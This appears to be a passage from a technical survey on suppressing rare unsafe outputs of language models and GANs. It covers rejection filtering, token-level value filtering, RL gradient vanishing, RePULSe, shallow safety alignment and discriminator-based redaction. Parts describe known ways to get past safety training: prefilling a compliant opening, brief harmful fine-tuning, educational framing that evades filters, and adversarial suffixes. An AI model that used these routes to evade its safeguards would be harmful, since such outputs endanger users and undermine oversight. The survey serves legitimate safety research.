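Filtering is less effective when unsafe outputs are common. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models resampling on easy and hard tasks, with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. On a hard task, correct answers are rare, so wrong answers make up a larger share of what the checker accepts. Similarly, a prompt designed to make the model misbehave raises the share of accepted replies that are unsafe. If 99% of replies to such a prompt are unsafe, half of the replies that the classifier above accepts are unsafe.

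Drawing more samples doesn't help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that picks at random among accepted answers and abstains if there are none. With a large sampling budget, its success rate reaches a ceiling set by the checker's errors. Extra attempts can also make a system less safe if it could refuse instead. In the same example, a system that refuses when its first attempt is rejected gives an unsafe reply about 1% of the time. This rises to 9% with up to ten attempts and 50% with unlimited attempts.

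The number of tries also matters in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025). Its method compares each draft with a second, guide model and stops after at most T attempts. This puts an upper limit on the probability of an output for every prompt, including those written by an attacker, but the limit grows in proportion to T.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Two independent classifiers with the error rates above would lower the one-in-a-million rate to about one in ten billion. Running the same classifier twice on one output may achieve much less because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes, the repeated verdicts are not independent. If the classifier always misses a particular kind of unsafe output, rejection leaves that kind as common as before.

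### Filtering while the model writes

Testing only finished outputs wastes computation when a text goes wrong early, and it prevents a service from showing the text as the model writes it. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filter individual tokens instead. At each step, their method draws a candidate token and estimates V, the probability that the finished reply will be safe if it continues from that token. The method accepts the token if the estimate is at least a threshold c, and otherwise draws another.

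With exact values of V, this would eliminate unsafe outputs for any c above zero, because V is zero for a finished unsafe reply. The filter would also always leave at least one token to choose. V for the text so far is the average of V over the possible next tokens, so at least one of them must score as high as the text so far. The result still wouldn't be the safe-conditioned distribution, which weights every token by V instead of applying a cut-off.

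Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on unnecessary interventions, meaning changes to replies that would have been safe anyway. For a single prompt with base rate ε, the share of safe replies affected is at most

c/(1 − c) · ε/(1 − ε)

At a base rate of one in a million, even a strict threshold of 0.99 would affect at most about one safe reply in 10,000. But the theorem doesn't bound how many unsafe replies get through, and it assumes exact values.

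In practice, a small network estimates V from the language model's internal activations. If a fixed number of candidates all fail, the program accepts the one with the highest estimate, so an unsafe reply remains possible. On three safety datasets, the share of replies judged harmless rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. Controlled decoding, an earlier method that reweights tokens exponentially, reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The new method's settings allowed unnecessary interventions in up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies. These limits are much higher than the one-in-a-million calculation suggests because unsafe replies to these prompts were common and the value estimates were imperfect. The same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the training data and judged the results, so any kind of harm it overlooks would be missing from both the labels and the judgments.

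*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster way to delete tokens and a correction for the distortion that deletion causes. Ordinary deletion tests every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. The faster method draws a token and tests it. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again from the rest. This gives exactly the same distribution as ordinary deletion but typically takes two or three tests. On a task of writing strings that match a pattern, it was about 50 times faster than testing the whole vocabulary.

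The correction uses the share of probability on permitted tokens at each step. A low share is a sign that the text has reached a point the safe-conditioned distribution would usually have avoided. In the mosquito example, deleting the forbidden word leaves a share of 0.1, while a gardening text keeps a share of 1. Weighting each text by its share turns the 50:50 split after deletion into the correct 9:91. The program estimates the shares from the tokens it has rejected, without testing the others. It writes several texts in parallel and tends to copy those with high weights and drop those with low ones.

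The correction raised accuracy from 18% to 53% on writing formal goals for a planning program, and from 78% to 90% on producing structured data. It made no difference to pattern matching. In all these tasks, a program could check partial text against formal rules. A safety filter would need to recognise that an unfinished reply is certain to end up unsafe, which is much harder than checking whether it breaks a grammar rule. When unsafe outputs are rare, the distortion that the correction removes is also tiny.

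### Is there a floor under the harmful rate?

Dutt and colleagues argue that filtering can't fully remove the harm that support-preserving training leaves. Suppose the trained model can still produce harmful replies to some prompts, and a filter may query it at most n times per prompt. According to their proposition, there is a constant cₙ > 0 such that every filter within this limit leaves a harmful rate of at least cₙ.

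The proposition is false as stated, because a filter that always returns the same fixed refusal makes no queries and never returns anything harmful. The argument works if the filter must return one of n samples from the model, since all n could be harmful. But the floor may then be very low, because a perfect filter would do as well as best-of-n selection with a perfect scorer. The constant can also shrink towards zero as n grows, so the proposition doesn't imply that the harmful rate will level off.

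The appendix gives two theorems meant to establish larger floors. The first assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie modern cryptography. It uses constructed models whose harmful outputs have a hidden feature that no efficient filter can detect, so any efficient filter leaves a distribution at least a fixed distance from the safe-conditioned one. That distance need not consist of harmful outputs, because a filter that always returns a fixed refusal outputs nothing harmful and is still far from the safe-conditioned distribution. The construction also doesn't show that the harmful outputs of ordinary language models have such a hidden feature. The second theorem concerns filters that learn only statistical averages about the model. Its floor is proportional to d/m, where d measures how complex the set of harmful outputs can be and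 m is the number of queries, so this floor also falls as the filter makes more queries.

The experiments used innocently framed cybersecurity prompts and unsafe prompts from a public dataset. The simplest filter, called black-box, drew up to 64 replies and returned the one with the lowest risk score.

| Model | Harmful rate, 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
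| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two other filters gave similar patterns. One also used the length of a reply and signs of confidence, and the other set its risk threshold from repeated queries. A more elaborate filter, which checked for exploit patterns and step-by-step procedures and had the model criticise its own replies, also left the rate above zero.

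If each draw from the largest model independently had a 24% chance of being harmful, and the filter recognised harm perfectly, 64 draws would leave a harmful rate of about 10⁻⁴⁰. The measured rate was 9%, so the filter must have made mistakes, nearly every reply to some prompts must have counted as harmful, or both. Keyword rules determined both the black-box filter's risk scores and the final labels. Such rules can mislabel a harmless lesson on software security as an attack because it uses the same vocabulary, and resampling won't help in that case. They can also miss harmful instructions inside a story or an educational explanation. Dutt and colleagues report that the harmful replies that got through typically had an educational framing or gave usable guidance alongside a disclaimer.

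The rates were also still falling between 16 and 64 queries, by a quarter for the largest model, so they are only weak evidence of a permanent floor. And because they start at 24% or more, they can't show how filtering affects outputs that occur once in a million.

Dutt and colleagues describe the floors they measured as evidence of persistent risk in the settings they tested, "rather than definitive lower bounds" for all safety methods. They say their results do not show that alignment is impossible or that existing systems are inevitably unsafe. They also acknowledge that they used heuristic labels instead of human judgements and that their prompts don't cover every kind of attack.

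## Why training seldom corrects what it seldom samples

If one in a million of the model's outputs is unsafe, a reinforcement learning run that samples 100,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of drawing no unsafe ones, in which case the penalty for unsafe outputs never applies. The exponential tilt with λ/β = 10 would lower the rate to 4.5 in 10¹¹, but a run without unsafe samples provides no direct information about which outputs to suppress.

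### How the penalty signal vanishes

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, draws outputs y from the current model q and moves the parameters in the direction

(r(y) − baseline) · ∇ ln q(y)

averaged over the draws. The gradient ∇ ln q(y) is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The baseline is often the average reward of the other outputs drawn for the same prompt, so outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. If every output drawn for a prompt is safe and earns the same reward, all the differences are zero and the parameters don't move.

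A model with a single parameter shows how fast the signal fades. Let u be the current unsafe rate and z = ln(u/(1 − u)) its log-odds, and suppose that training adjusts only z. The average penalty is λu. Since du/dz = u(1 − u), gradient descent on the penalty changes z at the speed

dz/dt = −λu(1 − u)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The unsafe rate itself then changes at the speed

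du/dt = −λu²(1 − u)² ≈ −λu²

when u is small. This means that 1/u grows at the constant speed λ, so

u ≈ 1/(1/ε + λt)

One factor of u appears because the model seldom produces an unsafe output to penalise. The other appears because a given change in log-odds changes a small probability by only a small amount.

With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 1, lowering the unsafe rate from 50% to 1% takes about 108 steps. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million takes about a million more, and from there to one in a billion takes about a billion more. A model that starts at one in a million needs a million steps to halve its rate.

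A KL penalty does not restore the signal. If z₀ is the log-odds of the base model, the speed becomes

dz/dt = −u(1 − u) · (λ + β(z − z₀))

The second bracket is zero at z = z₀ − λ/β, the exponential tilt, so the ideal solution is unchanged. But the factor u(1 − u) slows convergence to it throughout.

An update that lowered the log-odds at a constant speed k would reduce the odds of rare and common outputs equally fast, proportionally. The odds would shrink in proportion to e^(−kt), so with k = 1 a thousandfold reduction would take 6.9 units of t, whether the odds started at one in a hundred or one in a million.

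The calculation assumes plain gradient descent on a parameter that controls nothing else. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales each parameter's updates by their recent size, which would offset much of the slowdown in this one-parameter model. It helps far less when common outputs also produce large updates to the same parameter, and it can't help when the sample contains no unsafe output.

### Heavier penalties and tail objectives

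A developer could try to restore the speed by raising λ to a million. The average update would then be as large as for a common failure, but 90% of runs with 100,000 samples would still contain no unsafe output. In most of the other runs, a single unsafe output would cause one very large update.

Reward transformations apply the same idea more gently. Zhao and colleagues test one that subtracts a multiple of exp(−b · r(y)) from the reward, with b positive. This hardly changes high rewards but makes low ones much lower. It increases the penalty when the model produces a bad output but doesn't change how often the model produces one.

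Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average reward of the tail, the worst fraction f of outputs. Suppose unsafe outputs receive a fixed penalty and all other outputs receive the same reward. If the unsafe rate u is below f, unsafe outputs make up u/f of the tail, and maximising CVaR lowers their log-odds 1/f times as fast as minimising the average penalty. With f at 0.01%, that is 10,000 times as fast. But a program that finds the tail by ordinary sampling discards 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs, and at an unsafe rate of one in a million, 99% of those it keeps are safe. If u is above f, the tail contains only unsafe outputs, so making them slightly rarer doesn't change the CVaR and the gradient is zero.

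Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied CVaR training in small environments. One attempt to make it more efficient works only when the ideal sampling distribution has an exact formula or when a designer can adjust some setting to make bad outcomes more common. Neither condition generally holds for a language model.

Unlikelihood training takes examples of text the model should avoid and minimises −ln(1 − q) for each token, where q is the token's probability. In the one-parameter model, the loss is −ln(1 − u) and the log-odds fall at speed u, so u follows the same slow curve even though every training example is unsafe. Minimising ln u instead lowers the log-odds at speed 1 − u, which is almost constant when u is small.

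| What training minimises | Speed at which the log-odds fall | Time from one in a million to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average penalty, with λ = 1 | u | 1 billion |
| Average penalty in the worst 0.01% of outputs | 10,000u | 100,000 |
| Unlikelihood loss, −ln(1 − u) | u | 1 billion |
| Log-probability, ln u | 1 | 6.9 |

(Time is the number of steps times the learning rate. The last two rows assume a supply of unsafe examples.)

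For longer texts, the unlikelihood loss depends on the probability of each token, not of the whole text. Compared with minimising the log-probability, it gives a token of probability q a weight of q/(1 − q), which is 1 when q is one half and about a millionth when q is one in a million. For the earlier 500-token unsafe text, where each token had a probability of 0.973, the weight would be about 36. Unlikelihood training can therefore suppress a rare text made of likely tokens, but it does little to suppress a text that is rare mainly because one of its tokens is already unlikely. Zhao and colleagues expect it to work quickly at the start of training and poorly on low-probability outputs later, though they did not test this.

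### RePULSe: a second model that looks for bad outputs

Minimising the log-probability of unsafe outputs requires examples of them to train on. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce these examples while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the original model.

The second model aims at a target distribution τ, which favours outputs with low rewards:

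τ(y) ∝ q(y) · exp(−b · r(y))

This exponential tilt runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. Suppose b = 10 and unsafe outputs have rewards 2 lower than safe ones. The target then multiplies the current model's odds of an unsafe output by 485 million, so if the current model is unsafe once in a million draws, the target is unsafe 99.8% of the time. The factor q(y) directs the search towards the bad outputs that the current model is most likely to produce, and the target changes as that model improves. In limited tests, a target built from the original model p worked less well.

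Nobody can sample exactly from τ, so the second model serves as a proposal distribution π. Earlier, importance sampling helped to estimate how often a rare output occurs; here it supplies training examples. The proposal can begin as a copy of q, and each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw several outputs for each prompt from π and weight each by τ(y)/π(y), divided by the sum of these ratios.
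2. Use the weighted outputs to move π closer to τ.
3. Lower the log-probability that q gives to the same weighted outputs.
4. Draw fresh outputs from q and apply REINFORCE to them as usual.

The changes to q follow the gradient of a combined loss,

−E_q[r(y)] + w · E_τ[ln q(y)]

with τ held fixed while computing the gradient. The first term maintains the average reward and may include a KL penalty. The weight w controls the emphasis on bad outputs, and w = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The best values were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger ones reduced the average reward too much.

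In the one-parameter model, the second term lowers the log-odds at speed w · (τ(U) − u), where τ(U) is the target's unsafe rate. While the target is almost always unsafe, this speed stays close to the constant w. With the numbers above, τ(U) falls to one half when u reaches about two in a billion, and the signal then starts to fade again.

A target that kept all outputs with reward below a threshold and dropped the rest would avoid this limit. It did worse in preliminary tests, perhaps because the proposal gets no training signal when none of the sampled outputs falls below the threshold.

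#### Covering every kind of failure

Suppose the target τ is half insults and half instructions for making weapons, but the proposal π produces only insults. KL(π‖τ) is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas KL(τ‖π) is infinite because the proposal never produces the weapons instructions. A method that minimises KL(π‖τ), as KL-penalised reinforcement learning would, can settle on one kind of failure. Training does not directly correct failures that the proposal misses, so RePULSe minimises KL(τ‖π), often called the mass-covering divergence.

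Distributional policy gradient, which GUARD uses to train its proposal, is a simpler algorithm that minimizes the same divergence. Zhao and colleagues found that it could get stuck. If all the proposal's outputs for a prompt happened to be identical, the algorithm raised the probability of that output, making repetition still more likely. Their preferred algorithm, a form of contrastive twist learning, has a second term that cancels the update in this situation.

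Applying REINFORCE to the bad outputs, with their average reward as the baseline, taught the model to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst, because these scored above the average. Lowering the probability of every sampled output avoids the problem.

### Tests of RePULSe

In the first test, DistilGPT2, a small language model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any of 19 listed tokens, all swear words or insults. Because the completions were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

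PPO and a version of REINFORCE lowered this probability quickly at first but made little progress after that, much as the one-parameter model predicts. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout the run and ended at a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. None of these runs had a KL penalty, and by the end the model's typical completions were phrases such as "member member". With a KL weight of β = 10, completions were more varied, and RePULSe still produced fewer bad outputs than training on the transformed reward, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

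The larger tests used two small chat models:

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum output length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL weight β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reward below which an output is bad | −5 | −7 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |
| Held-out prompts × outputs per prompt | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |

Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some meant to elicit harmful replies. Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE, the transformed reward and a version of RePULSe that used the trained model as the proposal. Because RePULSe needs two sets of samples, they gave every method the same total number of samples, which allowed the others twice as many updates.

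RePULSe achieved a better combination of average return and bad-output rate than the alternatives on both models, although on SmolLM the advantage appeared only at the lower bad-output rates. Its advantage was larger when all methods made the same number of updates. RePULSe also appeared to reduce the success of an automated attack that adds a ten-token suffix to a prompt, but this test covered only ten prompts.

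None of these experiments reached bad-output rates as low as one in a million. In a related comparison, Zhao and colleagues measured the average return of the worst 0.01% of SmolLM outputs and the worst 0.3% of Llama outputs. They chose these fractions so that the rewards would resemble those of bad outputs, which suggests bad-output rates of very roughly one in 10,000 for SmolLM and three in 1,000 for Llama. Each SmolLM result combined 500,000 outputs from ten trained models. If the true rate were one in a million, a sample of that size would contain no bad output 61% of the time. The experiments used the same reward model to guide training and to identify bad outputs, so they do not show whether RePULSe suppresses harms that the reward model fails to detect.

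Rarer failures might be harder for the proposal to find. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that if a model produces few bad outputs at the start, the proposal may have little to learn from. SmolLM's training batches contained 250 outputs, so an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 4,000 batches drawn from the original model. The proposal could still reach that output gradually if mildly bad outputs led to worse ones, each with a slightly lower reward. Without such intermediate steps, it might not find the unsafe output.

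The benefit also depended on how long the models trained. With weaker KL penalties, which leave more room for the average return to improve, RePULSe fell far behind REINFORCE-based methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to regain the advantage if training continues close to convergence. They also warn that a capable proposal would be a harmful model, which would be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

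Once a model has reached the exponential tilt, any further suppression lowers the average return, but the minimum loss is small. Removing all the bad outputs and nothing else lowers the return by −β · ln(1 − u), where u is the bad-output rate. This is only 0.006 when u is 0.3% and β is 2. Large values of w lowered the return too much, so the updates probably changed many acceptable outputs as well.

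### When suppression spreads to related outputs

Because outputs share parameters, a small training step on output y also changes the log-probability of another output y′, by approximately

step size · (r(y) − baseline) · (∇ ln q(y) · ∇ ln q(y′))

The last factor is the dot product of the two gradients. If it is positive, penalising y also makes y′ less likely. If it is zero, the probability of y′ doesn't change, and if it is negative, y′ becomes more likely.

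Suppose a model often insults users and very rarely threatens them, and each training update lowers the log-probability of threats half as much as that of insults. If training makes insults 10,000 times rarer, threats become 100 times rarer, even if none appear in the sample. The effect weakens as insults become rarer, because training has fewer of them to penalise.

Zhao and colleagues found a sign of this in preliminary tests on SmolLM. They subtracted a fixed amount from the reward of bad outputs, which reduced the worst ones more when the penalty also covered somewhat milder ones. They suspect the improvement came from generalisation. The milder outputs were also more common, so training had more examples to learn from.

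A developer can't assume that every rare unsafe output is similar enough to a common one for training on the common one to correct it. Two equally harmful replies may differ in language, format or reasoning, and their gradients may have little in common. Conversely, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests sometimes starts refusing harmless ones with similar wording. Training can even affect parts of the same harmful reply very differently.

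### Why safety training changes mainly the first tokens

Safety training in two open chat models mostly affected how their replies began. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models on 330 harmful instructions. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". On harmful answers written by another model, the KL divergence between the chat and base versions was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

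Qi and colleagues made the base models nearly as safe as the chat models by starting their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Giving the chat models the start of a harmful answer raised their rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and changed its probabilities for the first few tokens most. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

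Qi and colleagues attribute the problem partly to sampling. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so reinforcement learning can rarely penalise the text that would follow one.

Two parameters are enough to reproduce this. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability c and, once it has begun to comply, gives harmful content with probability h. The unsafe rate is ch, and gradient descent on the penalty lowers the log-odds of c and h at the speeds

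λch(1 − c) and λch(1 − h)

Suppose the probability of complying, c, starts at 50%, and the probability of harmful content after a compliant opening, h, starts at 90%. The log-odds of complying initially fall five times as fast as the log-odds of harmful content after complying. By the time c has reached 0.1%, h is still 71%. The unsafe rate, ch, is then 0.07%, but anyone who can supply a compliant opening gets harmful content 71% of the time. Further training lowers both log-odds slowly because both speeds contain the factor ch.

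Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a more general result. Let hᵢ be the probability that the finished reply will be harmful, given its first i tokens. This is 1 − V in the earlier notation for filtering partial text. The gradient of the average harm is a sum over token positions, and position i contributes the average of

Cov(hᵢ, ∇ ln q(token i | text so far))

If the choice of token at a position doesn't change the expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position gets no training signal. This is true of every position after what Young calls the harm horizon, the point at which harm is fully determined. Before the horizon, the signal is still weak wherever the choice of token has little influence on harm. Young also shows that, for a weak penalty, the trained model's KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to the average variance in expected harm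 that the token there explains. This would explain why the divergence is concentrated at the first tokens.

Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to standard objectives when early tokens determine harm, and that better optimisation can't deepen it. The theorem holds exactly only when nothing the model writes after those tokens could make the reply safe, so a late refusal would not help either. If late recovery is possible, the optimal solution is not shallow, because the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by exp(−λ/β) after every opening, including a compliant one. With λ/β = 10, a base model's 90% rate of harmful replies after a compliant opening would fall to 0.04%. Trained models may not reach this rate because they rarely produce compliant openings during training.

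Training data can include the harmful openings that would otherwise be missing. Qi and colleagues trained a model on examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This made the model differ more from the base model at later tokens and often made it more robust to attacks, including those that supply a harmful opening.

Young proposes penalizing a model at every position of a harmful text for failing to produce a recovery token such as "Sorry". With a KL weight of 1 and a recovery penalty of 5 at a given position, the ideal solution raises a 1% chance of recovery to 60%. But the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance of recovery, so it again vanishes if recovery is very rare. Training directly on written refusals, as Qi and colleagues did, avoids this because it raises the log-probability of recovery, whose gradient is proportional to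 1 − p. Young offers no experiments and notes that stopping midway could sometimes be worse than finishing a reply and adding context. A model could also write "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful answer.

### How far trained models fall short of the limit

The comparison of best-of-n with PPO and GRPO by Monteiro Paes and colleagues also gives the size of the shortfall. They derive the largest possible gain in average reward at a given KL weight:

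gain = β · (KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q))

where q is the exponential tilt. They also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base model, so they could estimate it from 10,000 base-model outputs per prompt without training anything. They then ran 13 to 15 training configurations of each algorithm per task, with a 7-billion-parameter model answering harmful prompts and a 1-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts.

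| Largest gain in average reward | Safety | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| Best GRPO run | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| Best PPO run | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |

(Percentages are shares of the estimated limit. The two best PPO runs for summarisation were so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left them out of their main comparison. The next best reached 48%.)

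The comparison matches the methods on KL divergence but not on computing effort. Best-of-n could draw up to 10,000 outputs to produce each reply, while the GRPO runs drew 4 to 64 per prompt at each training step. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suspect a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods, but they don't isolate the cause. Too little sampling, too little training and poor settings could each contribute. The estimated limit may also be too low, because an output the base model produces once in a million draws will usually be missing from 10,000 samples.

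Rare unsafe outputs contribute almost nothing to these gaps. Even with a penalty of 10 reward units, eliminating a one-in-a-million failure would raise the average reward by only 0.00001.

The unsafe rate of the exponential tilt therefore poorly predicts that of a trained model. By the derivation of the tilt, a policy's shortfall in average return equals β times its KL divergence from the tilt, so a policy one nat away has a shortfall of β. If the tilt's unsafe rate is 4.5 in 10¹¹, that policy's unsafe rate could still be about 5%, by the two-outcome calculation.

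## Results from generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Researchers have used discriminators to reweight the outputs of trained generators, and have retrained generators to stop producing chosen kinds of image. This work includes some of the most direct measurements of how completely training can remove a set of unwanted outputs.

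### The discriminator as a density ratio

Write p for the generator's distribution and p_data for the distribution of real images. The discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images and adjusts its output D(y) to maximise

E_data[ln D(y)] + E_p[ln(1 − D(y))]

while the generator's training pushes this score down. For a fixed generator, an image y contributes p_data(y) ln D(y) + p(y) ln(1 − D(y)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(y) to zero gives the best discriminator:

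D(y) = p_data(y)/(p_data(y) + p(y))

It follows that

D(y)/(1 − D(y)) = p_data(y)/p(y)

An image with D = 0.8 is four times as common in the data as in the generator's output. If the generator matches the data perfectly, D is 0.5 for every image.

Unlike a language model, a GAN can't compute the probability of its own outputs, so a discriminator D is needed to estimate the ratio of the data distribution p_data to the generator's distribution p. If D is perfect, this ratio equals D/(1 − D), and multiplying p by it gives exactly p_data. If the training data also contain no unsafe images, every unsafe output gets a weight of zero, without a list of harms or a separate safety classifier.

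### Rejecting images with the discriminator

Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, turn the ratio into a rejection test. Let M be the largest value of p_data(y)/p(y). The program accepts each generated image with probability

p_data(y)/(M · p(y))

Suppose a generator produces A, B and C with the earlier probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the data are half A and half B. The ratios are 0.83, 1.67 and 0, so the acceptance probabilities are 0.5, 1 and 0. The program keeps 60% of its draws, half of them A and half B.

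With a real GAN, nobody can compute the best discriminator or the true value of M. Azadi and colleagues estimated M from 10,000 generated images. Under the exact rule, 98.9% of images then had an acceptance probability below one in 10,000. They shifted the formula so that more images would pass, so the accepted images are no longer guaranteed to match the data.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method still raised the Inception score of their best model from 62.4 to 76.1. This score is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is better when lower, fell from 14.8 to under 14.

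A more basic difficulty is that generated and real images may hardly overlap. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* that both probably lie on thin surfaces within the space of all possible images. If those surfaces barely meet, the true ratio is zero for almost every generated image, so the rejection test would accept almost none of them.

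Issenhuth and colleagues learn a weight for each set of random numbers fed into the generator. An additional network sets the weights to bring the generator's output closer to the data, measured by the Wasserstein distance. This distance depends on how far probability has to move, so the two distributions don't need to overlap. Training keeps the average weight near 1 and penalises weights above a limit m. The program accepts an input with probability equal to its weight divided by m, so about one input in m passes. It can reject an input before generating the image, and Issenhuth and colleagues report matching earlier methods with a fifteenth of the computation.

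The limit m on the weights also prevents a collapse. Without it, the optimal weights provably concentrate on the generated images nearest to the training examples. Because no weight can exceed m, no image can become more than m times as likely, which caps the density ratio at m.

### The best use of a fixed number of draws

Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, ask which acceptance rule is best if the program can afford only K draws, on average, for each image it keeps. Their answer is

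acceptance probability = min(c · p_data(y)/(M · p(y)), 1)

with c chosen so that one draw in K passes. Images that the generator produces much too rarely always pass, and the rest pass in proportion to their ratio. For a finite set of outputs, the rule brings the result as close to the data as the budget allows, whether one measures closeness by KL, chi-squared or any other member of a large family of divergences.

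Limiting a program to K draws is equivalent to capping the density ratio at K. Rejection changes each output's probability from p(y) to p(y) · a(y)/Z, where a(y) is its acceptance probability and Z is the overall acceptance rate. Since a(y) is at most 1 and Z is at least 1/K, no output can become more than K times as likely. Conversely, a program can reach any distribution q within the cap by accepting each output with probability q(y)/(K · p(y)).

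The earlier results on caps therefore apply. Removing an unsafe set with probability one in a million takes an average of 1.000001 draws per image. With a budget of 2 draws per image, even a completely wrong discriminator can at most double the unsafe rate.

On a grid of 25 clusters of points, a budget of 2.6 raised the share of well-placed points from 56% to 93%, compared with 90% for the 2018 method. On a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, accepting half the images lowered the FID from 1.97 to 1.58, and accepting a quarter lowered it only slightly further, to 1.57.

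Verine and colleagues obtained larger gains by training the generator to account for the later rejection. With a budget of 2, this lowered the FID on celebrity faces from 9.33 to 3.74. The images covered more of the variety in real photographs (recall rose from 58% to 65%), but fewer resembled real photographs (precision fell from 80% to 74%). The drop in precision could make outputs less safe, since some of the images that don't resemble the data may be the ones a developer wants to remove.

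None of these scores would reveal a failure that occurs once in a million images. The FID calculations typically used 50,000 images, and a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing no such failure.

### Deleting data does not remove the outputs

In *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) note that a developer can't make a third party who receives the model use a filter. They therefore edit the generator itself, which they call redaction.

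Deleting the unwanted examples from the training data and retraining, an obvious alternative to redaction, doesn't always stop a model from producing unwanted outputs. One counterexample fits a bell curve to numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and counts everything at least 1.5 from zero as unwanted. A bell curve fitted to the remaining numbers is narrower but, like every bell curve, still extends past -1.5 and 1.5. Even with unlimited data, deletion would only reduce the unwanted share from 13.4% to about 4.3%, while redaction requires eliminating it.

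Redaction also worked better than retraining on photographs. About 13% of the images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were aeroplanes. Deleting the aeroplanes and similar images from the data and retraining from scratch reduced this to 6.2%. Redaction reduced it to about 1% and took 30 passes through the data, compared with 200 for retraining. Deletion also cannot remove faults that were never in the training data, such as blurred images that a model produces because of its design.

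### Training against examples of what to avoid

Kong and Chaudhuri continue the GAN game from the pretrained networks with two changes. The real examples now include only safe images, and the fake examples are a mixture:

fake = w · generator's images + (1 − w) · examples from the unsafe set

The discriminator learns to reject unsafe images even if the generator rarely makes them. The training also uses label smoothing, which gives the discriminator targets such as 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

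According to their Theorem 1, the ideal generator then produces exactly the real data restricted to the safe set. The theorem assumes that the generator and discriminator can represent any function required, that training finds the optimum, and that the example unsafe images cover the whole unsafe set.

A short calculation without label smoothing shows why the result holds. Suppose a share e of the generator's images are unsafe and the others match the safe data perfectly. The best discriminator's score is then

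t ln t − (1 + t) ln(1 + t), where t = w(1 − e)

This falls as t rises, so the generator does best with e = 0. But the incentive to lower e further is tiny when e is already small. With w = 0.8, an unsafe rate of e raises the discriminator's score by about 0.65e, which is less than a millionth when e is one in a million.

Setting w to 1, which removes the unsafe examples, gives the same ideal generator and a similar incentive of 0.69e. In the ideal case, an ordinary GAN trained on safe data would do just as well. The unsafe examples help because real discriminators learn from limited samples. At w = 0.8, unsafe examples make up a fifth of the fakes, so a discriminator that failed to recognise them would score badly.

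As in reinforcement learning, the generator learns only from outputs it has produced. These experiments used batches of 64, so an image with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 15,600 batches.

Engineering design is a natural setting for this kind of training, because a simulation can supply many designs that break. Mixing failures with generated designs has a cost there, since a broken bracket may look almost exactly like a sound one. A discriminator with three classes (sound, failed and generated) keeps them apart. Given equal numbers of each, the ideal probabilities satisfy

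D_sound/D_failed = p_sound(y)/p_failed(y)

which measures how much more typical a design is of sound parts than of failures. A second ratio, D_sound/D_generated, measures how far the generator is from the sound designs. Training can use one to avoid failure and the other to preserve variety. Both are unreliable wherever a class has few examples.

#### Collecting bad images in rounds

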